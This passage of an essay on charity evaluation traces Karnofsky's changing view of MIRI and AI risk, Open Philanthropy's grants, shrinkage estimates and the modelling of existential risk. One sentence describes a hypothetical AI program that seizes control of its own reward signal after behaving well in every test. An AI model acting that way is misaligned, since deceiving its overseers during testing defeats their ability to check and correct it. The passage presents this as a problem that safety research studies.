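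Muehlhauser conceded that many of the institute's arguments were vague and that, as far as he knew, it had never tried hard to get endorsements. When he became executive director and phoned its advisers, most of them told him nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice. He said two former employees had committed the theft. The institute had won judgments requiring them to repay everything, had recovered several thousand dollars, and now had at least three staff members checking its accounts. The institute had concentrated on attracting supporters because a research team would need several million dollars a year and mathematicians who cared about the problem. He thought reforming the institute would be easier than starting again, since it already had donors, staff and experience.

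Muehlhauser and Karnofsky still disagreed about which charities to compare the institute with. Muehlhauser argued that AI was the most important existential risk and that the institute could reduce it in ways no other group could. Karnofsky wanted to compare the institute with every organisation that asks for donations, and he did not accept that the size of the future should outweigh everything else. He traced this difference to the debate over Pascal's Mugging.

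### Who argued from a tiny chance

In the February 2011 interview, Karnofsky told the institute's staff that he wouldn't support a project just because its success would be astronomically good. They agreed, and said, "Others may invoke Pascal's Mugging on our behalf but we don't." Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that the institute argued that the probability of a large impact was not tiny.

Yudkowsky put it most strongly in 2013, in the comments on Kaas's post. He considered paying the mugger a fallacy and was sure that most LessWrong readers wouldn't do it. He gave two reasons why people working on existential risk should not argue from small probabilities. First, they had projects with at least a medium probability of helping, which would beat any long shot competing for the same money. Second, someone who says that any probability, however small, is enough has stopped responding to evidence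 and has excused himself from providing any. The second reason closely resembles Karnofsky's 2010 complaint that the arguments he heard would sound equally good whatever the facts were. Yudkowsky asked who supposedly believed otherwise.

In Open Philanthropy's 2016 document *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky recalled that most of the supporters he met had agreed with many of his doubts about the institute and had argued mainly that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity. For some time he thought this was his main disagreement with them, although MIRI itself had consistently opposed such arguments. He later found that key staff at MIRI and at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group in Oxford, rarely used such arguments and usually expected to show that an important scenario had a probability of at least 1% or 10%.

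So his rejection of "even a chance" applied to a group of donors but not to the institute's own case. Tallinn put the chance of humanity dying from an AGI disaster in double digits, but that alone can't settle the matter for a donor, because a donation's value depends on how much it changes that chance. Suppose the risk is 10%, the institute has a 1% chance of preventing the disaster if it would otherwise happen, and it will spend $10 million before then. On average, a gift of $10,000 then lowers the risk by 10% × 1% × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Counting only the 7 billion people then alive, that is worth 7,000 lives, compared with about 18 from giving to VillageReach.

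The one-in-a-million chance is small partly because the donor pays for only a thousandth of the work. As Beckstead had argued about voting, a small share in a joint effort isn't a case of Pascal's Mugging. The 10% is a claim about AI that is open to debate. The 1% is the weak figure, because nobody knew whether the Singularity Institute's theory would help, do nothing or make matters worse. Nearly everything in the 2012 critique bears on that figure, including the objections unrelated to Pascal's Mugging. Yudkowsky's confidence that AI was dangerous doesn't support the 1%.

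### How Karnofsky changed his mind

By 2016 Karnofsky considered AI risk an outstanding cause for philanthropy. When he first heard the institute's ideas in 2007, he already accepted that very powerful AI was possible, that it could be among the most important developments in history, and that nothing guaranteed it would have humane goals. He held back mainly because people with relevant expertise didn't endorse the institute's views. He assumed that any topic so important would have a community of experts, and that if they were silent, they probably knew of strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state. In 2012 his best guess was that the distinction between tools and agents was one of those counterarguments. Friends of his in technical fields often found it intuitive.

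His view of the experts began to change when he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly either uninterested in the risks or afraid of seeming unserious if they discussed them, and didn't necessarily have reasons for dismissing them. GiveWell's project for more speculative giving began a brief investigation of AI risk in January 2014. By June he guessed that people were neglecting the problem and had no good reason to think it could wait.

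The largest change came with *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of machines smarter than people. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and found its message very similar to the institute's, though clearer and more careful, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it got a lot of favourable attention. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky didn't find the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. His friends in the field told him many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. After a conference on the subject in early 2015, he concluded that the strong hidden counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

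An example with made-up numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose experts who have examined an argument stay silent 90% of the time when it is weak and 10% of the time when it is strong. Their silence then multiplies the odds that the argument is weak by nine. But if they have never examined it, they would be silent either way, so their silence is not evidence. Someone who had lowered the odds that the argument is strong to 1 to 20 because of the silence should return them to 9 to 20 on learning that the experts never examined it. That raises the probability from about 5% to 31% without any new information about AI.

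Karnofsky's views on AI itself also changed. He learned more about deep learning, in which a program learns patterns from large amounts of data, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. With reinforcement learning, an agent might be much easier and faster to build than a tool, and both methods made it very hard to see how a program reached its answers. This conflicted with what he had told Tallinn in 2011, when he found it hard to imagine a machine acquiring general intelligence by trial and error and expected programmers to understand intelligence first and then write it down as a procedure. In 2016 he still saw some potential in tools. During 2015 he had also changed his mind about how soon transformative AI might arrive.

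Karnofsky had also come to expect more of speculative work in general. In 2007 he believed that reasoning alone was extremely unreliable, and that people succeeded by trying things and adjusting to the results. His staff then looked at 100 claimed successes in the history of philanthropy, and he was surprised by how many were impressive and how closely some followed the original plan. He was also struck by thinkers such as Jeremy Bentham, who used simple logic to reach conclusions that repelled his contemporaries, including support for women's rights and for decriminalising homosexuality. Karnofsky tried to avoid counting only successes, for example by looking for famous scientists who had been badly wrong outside their own subjects. He found fewer than he expected, though this was private reading and not a systematic count.

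He also thought that his changing social circle had a real but relatively minor influence on him. He shared a house with Beckstead and had been particularly impressed by Shulman's reasoning. MIRI had also become more focused, which addressed one of the complaints he had made in 2012.

He kept much of his earlier position. He still thought it unwise to bet on an idea just because it seems logical and has no obvious flaw, and he wanted thorough investigation before any serious commitment. He thought that many people in effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, gave too little weight to feedback from results. He also thought that donors with little time could very reasonably support GiveWell's top charities, and he rejected the claim that doing so is irrational for anyone who cares about future generations. He did not withdraw the mathematics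 of 2011 anywhere in the document, or accept an argument based on an infinitesimal chance.

### Caution or delay

Karnofsky's account of himself reflects well on his method. He didn't feel that he should, and easily could, have changed his mind sooner. He had listened to the other side at length, and he thought he had changed his mind because of new observations, not because he had discovered a logical mistake. He acknowledged that others had educated themselves better with similar effort and had rationally disagreed with him.

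For this to be right, the evidence that moved Karnofsky must have been unavailable in 2012, or too hard to get. Some of it was unavailable, since *Superintelligence* had not appeared, MIRI had not yet improved, and much of the excitement about deep learning came later. But the most important fact was that AI researchers hadn't considered the institute's arguments, and Tallinn had told him in May 2011, from his own conversations, that AI developers weren't necessarily aware of these issues. In June Tallinn repeated that developers of specialised AI usually weren't. The institute's staff had also told Karnofsky in February that Tallinn had spent several days around San Francisco looking for someone with a good rebuttal and found nobody.

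Tallinn was a donor to the institute, so Karnofsky had reason to want a second source. He could easily have found one by asking a few dozen AI researchers whether they knew the argument and what was wrong with it. He did something like this in 2013 and 2014. Until 2011 he had hardly treated the question as part of his job, and even then he pursued it mostly in his own time.

The evidence about AI would also have to have become stronger, not just the list of people who took it seriously. The changes in machine learning count toward this. The reception of Bostrom's book counts for less, since by Karnofsky's own description the book repeated arguments he already knew. Muehlhauser remains cautious about how far the evidence goes. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he encouraged people who think superintelligence would kill everyone to say so loudly, but warned that public argument can achieve only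 so much while the evidence for the risks, and for ways to reduce them, is "this unclear".

To argue that Karnofsky's method delayed a sound conclusion, a critic has to show that he changed his mind, that his new conclusion is sound, and that earlier money could have bought something useful. It isn't clear that the institute itself could have done much with more money. Its staff said in early 2011 that they had no immediate plans for more funding, and Tallinn agreed that they seemed to have enough for what they were doing. Some people also doubted the kind of research it favoured. The blogger jefftk, in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, recalled thinking in 2015 that mathematical-style safety work was unlikely to be productive, and found that his notes from a later talk with Amodei strongly fitted this view. A better case for early funding would involve other recipients, such as AI researchers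 who might have taken up the problem three years sooner. The critic would have to name them and estimate what they would have achieved.

Amodei had his own reasons for holding back in 2011. He joined Karnofsky's phone call with Tallinn, who compared work on AI safety to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or one that looked quite different from what they imagined, and that "the actions we associate with defusing the bomb" might be the most likely to set it off. He thought the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they probably wouldn't apply to what actually happened. That August he gave a similar reason for not acting on biological warfare, saying that people understood it too poorly.

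This is a good reason not to act on a theory, but it doesn't justify leaving the problem unstudied. If a project is equally likely to do 100 units of good or 100 units of harm, carrying it out without further research has an expected value of zero. If research can show beforehand which it will do, the donor can fund it only if it will do good, which raises the expected value to 50 units before subtracting the cost of the research. Both men could therefore have refused to fund the institute and still paid someone to find out whether there was a bomb. This was consistent with Karnofsky's own mathematics, since he had said in November 2011 that a very high initial estimate can be a reason to investigate.

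Amodei later concluded that the danger was close enough to act on. In jefftk's notes, the risk is much higher if AGI needs only extensions of existing methods and a lot of scaling. By January 2026, Amodei was deeply worried that governments, technology companies and the public were vastly underestimating what could go wrong, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). City AM's *How seriously should we take Anthropic founder's 'civilisational threat' essay?* reports that he still called the danger plausible, but not inevitable or necessarily probable. His 2011 warning that a well-meant attempt to prevent a disaster might cause one applies as much to his own decision to found an AI company as it did to the institute.

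The evidence supports only a limited criticism of Karnofsky. He had good reasons in 2012 not to give to the institute, and several of them didn't depend on shrinkage. His mistake was to treat the experts' silence as a considered judgment, which made an inexpensive inquiry seem less urgent than it was. Shrinkage neither caused nor corrected this mistake, because the formula uses whatever evidence a person enters.

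Karnofsky therefore resolved to spend more time investigating ideas that seem important and strange, to read less into a lack of expert support, and to demand less proof before concluding that experts simply haven't engaged with an idea. One success isn't enough to establish whether this is a better rule. Judging it would require a list of the strange ideas that experts ignored, including those that turned out to be worthless, and an estimate of the effort needed to investigate them all.

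## How later evaluators handle weak evidence

When Karnofsky made AI risk a priority in 2016, he still distrusted the calculations that made it look far better than everything else. He led a foundation with a large budget, and he limited how much of it could be allocated on any one set of assumptions. Other evaluators have preferred to put weak estimates into a model and shrink them there, and GiveWell uses both approaches to some extent.

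### Dividing money between worldviews

Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) explained why Open Philanthropy didn't base all its giving on its best guess. He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, such as proven health programs, better treatment of farm animals, or the prevention of global catastrophes. People with different worldviews may disagree about facts, values, or how to act when unsure of either.

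Karnofsky used hens to show how far apart the results can be. Open Philanthropy estimated that corporate campaigns spare over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen then has two years that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 years of hen life. GiveWell estimated that saving a year of human life with mosquito nets cost about $100. Someone who values the two kinds of life equally should think the campaigns 10,000 times as good as the nets, and someone who thinks hens have no moral importance should think the campaigns worthless. Karnofsky thought it unlikely that the right exchange rate falls in the narrow range that makes the two options about equally good.

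He accepted that this is a reason to put all the money behind one worldview. A foundation that achieves nothing doesn't go bankrupt, so it has less reason to hedge than an investor does. His case for spreading the money began with diminishing returns. He guessed that in causes such as farm animal welfare and AI risk, a funder already giving tens of millions of dollars a year could give ten times as much and achieve only about twice as much.

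Suppose a budget is to be divided among ten worldviews, and spending ten times as much on any one of them always does twice as much good. If a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good when spent on the best worldview and 1 unit when spent on any other, then spending everything on the best achieves 10 units, while an even split achieves 14. If the best worldview is instead k times as good as the others, concentrating achieves 2k units and an even split achieves k + 9, so concentrating does more good when k is above 9. An uneven split can do better than either, but it still gives the other worldviews little when k is large. The ideal budget gives the best worldview 10 times as much as each of the others when k is 5, and more than 500,000 times as much when k is 10,000.

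The argument from diminishing returns therefore doesn't work against someone who multiplies by 10^16 future lives, and Karnofsky said that it works only for worldviews of reasonably similar expected value. He needed a separate reason to think that they are similar. He admitted that his reason was hard to model formally, but said it was probably something like cluster thinking. He also objected that people who favour work on the far future even if there is a 99% chance that the arguments for it are misguided leave themselves no realistic way to change their minds. Alexander Berger, who now runs the organisation, expresses a similar view in a conversation that *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* quotes: "I just trust philosophy a little bit less."

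Karnofsky also had an argument for people who think worldviews can't be compared at all. If people with different values didn't yet know which of them would become rich, they might agree that whoever did would put some money into the causes the others care about, up to the point of diminishing returns. By his rough estimate, the rich person would lose at most half of what they could have achieved by their own standards, and everyone else would gain a lot.

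The organisation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, now argues mainly that there is often no common measure for saying that one worldview matters more than another. *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. The organisation allocates money according to how credible it finds each worldview, and accepts that this won't maximise impact by any one standard. This applies sandboxing to a whole budget, because if someone discovered that the future could hold a thousand times as many people, the catastrophe worldview would become no more credible and need not get any more money.

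The method has the same weakness that Cotton-Barratt found in averaging across models. Someone has to decide what counts as a separate worldview, just as someone has to decide what counts as a separate model. If AI and pandemics counted as two worldviews, catastrophic risk might get a larger share of funding even though nobody had learned anything new. Coefficient Giving says it has no precise formula for balancing worldviews.

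An argument about values also cannot settle whether a research institute can lower the risk from AI. Unlike the moral question of whether hens matter, this is mostly a factual question, and a funder that has set aside money for catastrophic risk still has to answer it. The method does not help most donors either. Karnofsky did not think it made sense for someone giving $100 a year, or even $100,000, because such a donor gives too little to run into diminishing returns.

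### Why AI risk became a priority

To choose causes within its worldviews, Open Philanthropy asked how large a problem is (importance), how little others are doing about it (neglectedness), and whether more money would help (tractability). A donor who wants a number can define the three so that they multiply:

good per dollar = (good from solving the problem) × (share solved by 1% more resources) × (percentage increase that a dollar buys)

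For AI risk, the first factor can be astronomical, nobody has measured the second, and the third is fairly easy to find. Multiplying them would bring back the problem from 2011. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky instead discussed each factor in words.

On importance, he wrote that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He held this view "with moderate robustness", and held with high robustness that the chance was at least 1%. In 2010 Beckstead had asked him for this kind of lower bound, and he had been unable to give one for the Singularity Institute's chance of success. By 2016 he had one for the technology's arrival, but he still offered none for how far a grant would reduce the danger. His rough impression was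 that a catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, since people would take steps to prevent it.

He found the cause neglected because few organisations worked on it and academic researchers had little incentive to. His main reservation had long been tractability. He had objected that present research would be obsolete before AI became dangerous, but that objection is weaker if AI may be transformative within 20 years. Conversations with researchers had also convinced him that there were problems worth working on in any case. One was how to keep a program from taking control of the reward signal it learns from. Such a program might behave well in every test and take control only once it was capable enough. Even if the research failed, funding it would get more technically skilled people thinking about the danger.

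Alongside the case, Karnofsky listed his worries that he was in an echo chamber, that publicity about the risks might provoke premature regulation, and that preventing accidents might turn out to be easy. To test his views, his team asked 35 AI researchers for a conversation and spoke to 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, but a few prominent people who were probably sceptical declined to talk, and most of the researchers they spoke to had not thought much about the subject. The interviews are therefore only weak evidence that the danger was real, though they are decent evidence that experts had no decisive objection.

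He also committed mainly senior staff time, because he saw few grants that were ready to make. This fits his 2011 statement that a high rough estimate is a reason to investigate.

According to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*, the organisation now gives significantly more weight to importance and somewhat less to tractability, because it found tractability hard to judge more than a few years ahead. Its example is the campaign to build more housing in American cities, which it funded early and which later won major reforms. Cluster thinking recommends giving less weight to a judgement that has proved unreliable. But tractability is the check on the case for AI risk work, so a funder that gives it less weight relies more on the size of the stakes. *Evaluation Frameworks*, a criticism of the three criteria, treats them as a useful guide that doesn't match reality.

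### The grants to MIRI

Open Philanthropy's first general grant to MIRI, in 2016, was for $500,000. Beckstead led the investigation. Open Philanthropy had MIRI choose five of its best recent results, and asked eight outside academics and four technical advisers, including Amodei and Steinhardt, to help review them. Another staff member, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

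The reviewers were mostly unimpressed. The advisers' discussion suggested that the five results together were about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They generally doubted that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial to making AI safe, and thought the work especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came from deep learning within 20 years. Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It also had reservations about MIRI's undiplomatic communication, which it believed had put some mainstream researchers off the subject.

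Open Philanthropy gave the smaller sum partly because it did not trust its own verdict. MIRI had worked on the problem for years when few others did, so hardly anyone was clearly qualified to assess its work. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about such questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic. MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. Open Philanthropy also valued having researchers with an unusual approach, credited MIRI with having described the problem of giving machines the right goals by 2001, and wanted to compensate its staff for the time the review took.

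Uncertainty counted against the institute in 2012 but slightly in its favour in 2016. Both judgements are consistent with shrinkage, because the prior had changed. In 2012 Karnofsky fell back on a low opinion of untested charities. By 2016 his organisation considered AI risk an outstanding cause with very few people working on it full-time, so a weak negative review did less to lower its estimate of the institute. The judgements differed because the comparison group had changed, and the shrinkage formula doesn't specify which group to use.

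A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had written it a very positive review of one of the five results, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Open Philanthropy wrote that it was still sceptical after considering most of its advisers' opinions and arguments. But it found the case for a narrower claim "much more robust" than before, namely that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable.

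One review is a weak basis for that. A funder that consults enough experts will probably find an enthusiast, for the same reason that the best-looking of thirty charities tends to disappoint. Open Philanthropy answered that it had not previously found anyone of comparable standing who was similarly excited, and that it would not usually make such a grant for this reason alone. It was also less worried about appearing to endorse MIRI because it had by then made several other grants in the field.

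| Year | Amount | Main basis for the size of the grant |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | Doubts about the research, set against MIRI's other benefits |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | One very positive expert review |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | Combined judgements of a committee |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Combined judgements of the same committee |

These four grants come to about $14.6 million. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, Open Philanthropy explained that it saw the pros and cons much as before and that its committee for effective altruism support had set the amount. It gave the same explanation in 2020 for a grant almost three times as large. Averaging several people's judgements is sound practice in forecasting, but an outsider who sees only the committee's combined figure of $7,703,750 can't check the reasoning behind it.

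### A billion dollars in a year

Coefficient Giving now spends far more. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend).

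It gives two main reasons for the hurry. Many experts, and its own head of grantmaking, now expect transformative AI sooner because of rapid progress, the rise of AI agents that write code, and the revenue of AI companies. It also expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be able to use their money well. Since organisations need time to hire and plan, it considers a dollar today worth more than a dollar in two years.

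Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations to move faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. The 2016 grant to MIRI was a twentieth of the size but involved twelve reviewers and a day-long meeting.

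In Karnofsky's terms, this means fewer estimates for each grant. The loss may be small, because colleagues who read the same papers and talk to the same people share many of their errors. If any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.8, four reviewers provide only as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Outside sceptics would add more but take the longest to find and brief. Coefficient Giving says it still turns down many good proposals and that money is only a proxy for impact. It doesn't estimate how much these grants lower the risk.

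Coefficient Giving's other causes have grown as well. Berger reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, so AI work made up about a third of the total. For 2026 it has set aside $175 million for programs GiveWell recommends. Worldview diversification has protected the health programs from being crowded out, but it hasn't kept AI work from becoming a very large part of the budget.

### Where Coefficient Giving does calculate

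Coefficient Giving quantifies the value of most of its global health grants. Its *Cost-Effectiveness* defines one unit as the value of giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and counts a year of healthy life as 100,000 units. A grant should normally produce at least 2,000 units per dollar, or one year of healthy life for every $50.

One example is a cheap portable scanner that detects lead in paint. It helps only if regulators validate it, national governments use it, and lead in paint then falls. Open Philanthropy staff estimated the probability of each step and concluded that the project would cut the world's burden from lead by 0.16%, saving about 23,000 years of healthy life for $350,000. That is about 6,500 units per dollar, and they made the grant. Open Philanthropy says such calculations often involve dozens of assumptions.

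The estimate of 6,500 is the product of several guesses, so Karnofsky's 2011 argument applies to it. Suppose a donor thinks the typical proposal of this kind produces 500 units per dollar, with a log-normal prior whose standard deviation is half an order of magnitude (a factor of about three). If the estimate's error is just as large, 6,500 shrinks to about 2,500 and the scanner still meets the bar. If the error is a full order of magnitude, the estimate shrinks to about 1,400 and falls below it. Staff may already have been cautious about each step, in which case shrinking the total would count the same doubt twice. Coefficient Giving also considers expert advice and the quality of the people it funds.

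The bar would be useless for AI risk if staff applied it to unadjusted estimates. The donor whose $400,000 saves an expected 10 million lives, at 50 healthy years each, gets 125 million units per dollar, more than 60,000 times the bar. Nearly any AI proposal that isn't harmful would pass. A bar can separate good grants from bad ones only when the estimates are roughly the same size as the bar.

### GiveWell adjusts the inputs

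GiveWell has faced the opposite complaint, that it doesn't model its uncertainty enough. It publishes a single best guess for most figures, and in 2022 it ran a contest, Change Our Mind, that rewarded outsiders for criticising its work. Noah Haber, one of the winners, argued that programs with noisy estimates are more likely to clear GiveWell's bar by luck. Haber wanted GiveWell to give each input a probability distribution and run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for every input and calculates the result. GiveWell would then judge each program by a low point in the results, such as the 20th percentile.

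GiveWell answered in December 2023 with *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*. It agreed that the optimizer's curse would be a serious problem if it took published figures at face value, but said that it mostly doesn't. For example, a trial found that deworming children raises their income as adults by 10%. GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect because nobody has replicated it and it seems implausibly large given the small effects on schooling. It counts about three quarters of the measured effect of vitamin A supplements. It uses the result nearly unchanged for a drug that prevents malaria during the rainy season, where several good trials agree.

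With a prior centred on no effect, Karnofsky's formula keeps 13% of an estimate when the estimate's error is about 2.6 times the spread of the prior. GiveWell's staff instead choose discounts by comparing studies and judging what seems plausible, because specifying formal distributions would take a lot of time and still be subjective.

Judging programs by the 20th percentile on top of these discounts would penalise uncertainty twice. It would also build in risk aversion, which is not the purpose of shrinkage. In GiveWell's simplified model of mosquito nets in Uganda, the best guess is that a donation does 18 times as much good as giving cash to poor households. The middle half of the estimates runs from 7 to 27 times, so the 20th percentile is below 7. Under Haber's rule, a program certain to be 8 times as good as cash would rank above the nets, although GiveWell expects the nets to do more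 than twice as much good.

GiveWell considered removing all its discounts and shrinking the final cost-effectiveness estimate instead. It preferred to adjust the inputs because people have better intuitions about them. People can judge whether deworming plausibly raises income by 10%, but few have any sense of how cost-effective a deworming program should be.

GiveWell also found places where it had not followed its own method. Laboratory tests of whether mosquitoes resist insecticide are so noisy that in many countries the results range from 0% to 100%. GiveWell had simply averaged them by country, so it lowered its estimate for nets by 59% in Chad but only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. Another calculation implied that the rotavirus vaccine could prevent only 2% of young children's deaths from diarrhoea in the Indian state of Bihar, compared with 36% in a Nigerian state, even though a trial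 in India had found that it cut severe cases by about half. In both cases GiveWell had divided the data so finely that chance could produce large differences. It planned to correct the resistance figures by pulling them toward a regional average or using another team's statistical model.

GiveWell adopted part of the critics' proposal. It said it would publish the 25th and 75th percentiles for its main inputs and also run simulations for its top charities. It expected these steps to reveal errors and show where research would help most, but it continued to rank programs by its best guesses. A simulation can't correct for a benefit the model omits, so GiveWell also asks what experts think, whether it trusts a charity's management, and whether the case makes sense when explained in words. It cites cluster thinking as its reason for not turning every answer into a number. It concedes that it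 has no consistent way to weigh these answers, and that it usually can't find out whether its discounts make its estimates more accurate.

### What the critics wanted instead

Rao's *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* makes the fullest argument for modelling everything. Rao and two colleagues had given every input in GiveWell's model a probability distribution. Rao then shrank the results toward a normal prior with a mean of 0.01 units of value per dollar and a standard deviation of 0.005. New Incentives, which pays parents in Nigeria to have their children vaccinated, fell from second to fourth among GiveWell's top charities.

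Rao also showed that modelling only some of the uncertainty can give the wrong order. With an eighth of the full standard deviation in each estimate, the ranking didn't change. With a quarter, New Incentives fell to third, and with half it was already fourth. To see why, suppose one invented charity has an estimate of 0.04 with an error of 0.02, and another has an estimate of 0.03 with an error of 0.01. Under Rao's prior, they shrink to 0.012 and 0.014, so the second ranks higher. If an analyst captures only an eighth of each error, they shrink to 0.034 and 0.029, and the first ranks higher. The order differs because the errors in the second case are smaller compared with the prior, even though the ratio between them is the same.

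Partial modelling can also be unfair. If analysts include only errors that are easy to measure, such as a trial's margin of error, they penalise a charity more for a small trial that closely matched its program than for a large trial that took place somewhere quite different.

These are good reasons not to trust a half-finished simulation, but they don't show that New Incentives should rank fourth. Rao called the normal prior convenient and probably wrong. The inputs also already included GiveWell's discounts, so the final adjustment may have counted some doubts twice. Rao later added a note withdrawing support for some of the arguments, but didn't specify which.

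Other readers replied to the policy, which Adam Salisbury, a senior research associate at GiveWell, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. One argued that the curse hardly matters if GiveWell only needs to rank charities correctly and the true differences between them have fatter tails than the errors. The best programs would then be so far ahead that errors would rarely place a bad one among them. This may be true of health programs with good trials. For AI charities, a single guess can make estimates differ by a factor of a billion, so the errors are probably larger than the true differences.

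Another reader wondered whether deworming is a mild case of Pascal's mugging, since the whole case depends on one surprising result. A constant discount doesn't protect against this. If the trial had found that deworming doubled income, keeping 13% of that effect would still leave an implausible 13% gain. A third reader supplied a theorem showing that if the error is normal and its size is fixed, a larger result always raises the final expectation, whatever the prior. Karnofsky's curve falls only if the error grows with the claim. GiveWell's staff can get the same effect if they remember to choose a harsher discount for a less believable result.

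### Models that include existential risk

GiveWell's method depends on inputs that people can compare with other evidence. No such evidence exists for the chance that a research grant prevents extinction, so anyone modeling AI charities has to shrink the final figure. Michael Dickens did this in a series of 2016 posts, applying log-normal and Pareto (power-law) priors to both GiveWell's charities and AI safety work.

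The result of such a comparison depends heavily on the size of the error in each estimate. Suppose good evidence suggests that a health charity is 100 times as good as a typical charity, with an error of half an order of magnitude, and a much rougher estimate suggests that an AI charity is a million times as good. With a log-normal prior whose standard deviation is one order of magnitude, the health charity's expected value shrinks to 68 times that of a typical charity. The AI charity's expected value is still higher unless the error in its estimate exceeds about 2.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of 300. With a Pareto prior and α = 1.5, the health charity's expected value shrinks to 27 times that of a typical charity, and the AI charity's falls below it once the error exceeds about 1.6 orders of magnitude, a factor of 40. Under either prior, an analyst who is unsure whether the AI estimate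 might be wrong by a factor of 30 or 1,000 can't say which charity has the higher expected value.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies how to compare causes, took up the question again in 2023 with a cross-cause model, a study of risk aversion, and David Rhys Bernard's model of forecasts about the distant future.

Any model that compares mosquito nets with extinction risk on one scale has to deal with ranges that cover many powers of ten. Suppose an analyst thinks a grant lowers the risk by somewhere between one in a trillion and one in a million, and treats each power of ten in that range as equally likely. The middle value is one in a billion, but the mean is 72 in a billion. Raising the top of the range tenfold multiplies the mean by almost nine, while lowering the bottom tenfold reduces it by only 14%. The result depends almost entirely on the most optimistic figure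 the analyst is willing to consider, and running a simulation thousands of times adds no evidence for that figure.

Risk aversion can count for or against a gift to reduce extinction risk, depending on what the donor wants to avoid. The $10,000 gift that lowers a 10% risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 7,000 present lives in expectation. A simple way to express risk aversion is to square the probability of the good outcome. A donor who dislikes making no difference squares the one in a million, and the gift is then worth 0.007 lives, far below the 18 that VillageReach would save. A donor who instead fears a bad outcome for the world squares the chance of survival before and after the gift. The squared chance rises from 81% to 81.00018%, which makes the gift worth 12,600 lives.

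Bernard's model deals with time, and shrinks forecasts more the further ahead they look. Karnofsky's formula can illustrate the idea. Suppose a project promises the same benefit every year for a million years, and the donor's prior for each year is centred on zero. After ten years the forecast's error is as large as the spread of the prior, so the donor counts half the benefit. What happens later depends on how the error grows:

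| Variance of the forecast's error | Share counted after 100 years | Total counted, in years of full benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Grows in proportion to time | 9% | 115 |
| Grows with the square of time | 1% | 16 |
| Grows in proportion to time, then stops at 100 years | 9% | 91,000 |

In the first row, a million years of benefit count as only 115 years. On the same assumptions, 50 years of benefit from a health program would count as 18, so the long-term project's lead falls from 20,000 times to about 6. This is a better explanation of why a donor might hesitate over the far future than a general distrust of large numbers, because people have some evidence of how quickly forecasts go wrong. But that evidence covers decades at most, and the first and third rows agree for the first hundred years and then diverge by a factor of 800.

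Extinction may also be an exception to the usual pattern, in which forecasts of a program's effects get worse over time because other events intervene. After a thousand years, nobody can tell whether a school still matters, but nothing reverses extinction. The main uncertainty about an AI charity is whether it prevents extinction, and that same uncertainty applies to every later year. Shrinking the estimate of each year's benefit separately would then discount too much. A defender of the model can reply that the charity may only postpone extinction, so that the benefit also fades.

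### Choosing an AI safety fund in 2026

Donors who want to support AI safety can now choose between several funds. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a guide to them, lists each funder's background, its view of what the field needs, some figures, and how to get involved. One fund began in 2026 to make fast grants to new projects and individuals. Another, which started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000. The guide describes the funders but doesn't rank them by how much good a dollar does. For Coefficient Giving's AI work, the compiler used only the public grants and did not know the total of the others.

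In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, EA Funds stresses its staff. It credits the recent success of its Animal Welfare Fund mainly to a full-time head who hired a strong team. It has now hired a full-time team for AI, led by Lowe Lundin, who previously ran an AI grantmaking program at another foundation. Loïc Watine, who became director of EA Funds in January 2026, spent 16 years in the charity sector.

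A cluster thinker would ask for evidence about people and their records, which avoids multiplying a guess by 10^16. Such evidence is closer to that in the 2012 critique than to anything GiveWell publishes on mosquito nets. The Animal Welfare Fund's growth shows that a full-time team can raise money and carry out an ambitious plan. A donor choosing an AI fund would also want to see its past grants, including those that achieved nothing, with what the fund expected from each and what happened. Few of these grants will show whether the world became safer, but they can show whether the research appeared, whether other researchers used it, and how often the fund's predictions were right.

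## How robust the case for AI risk work is in 2026

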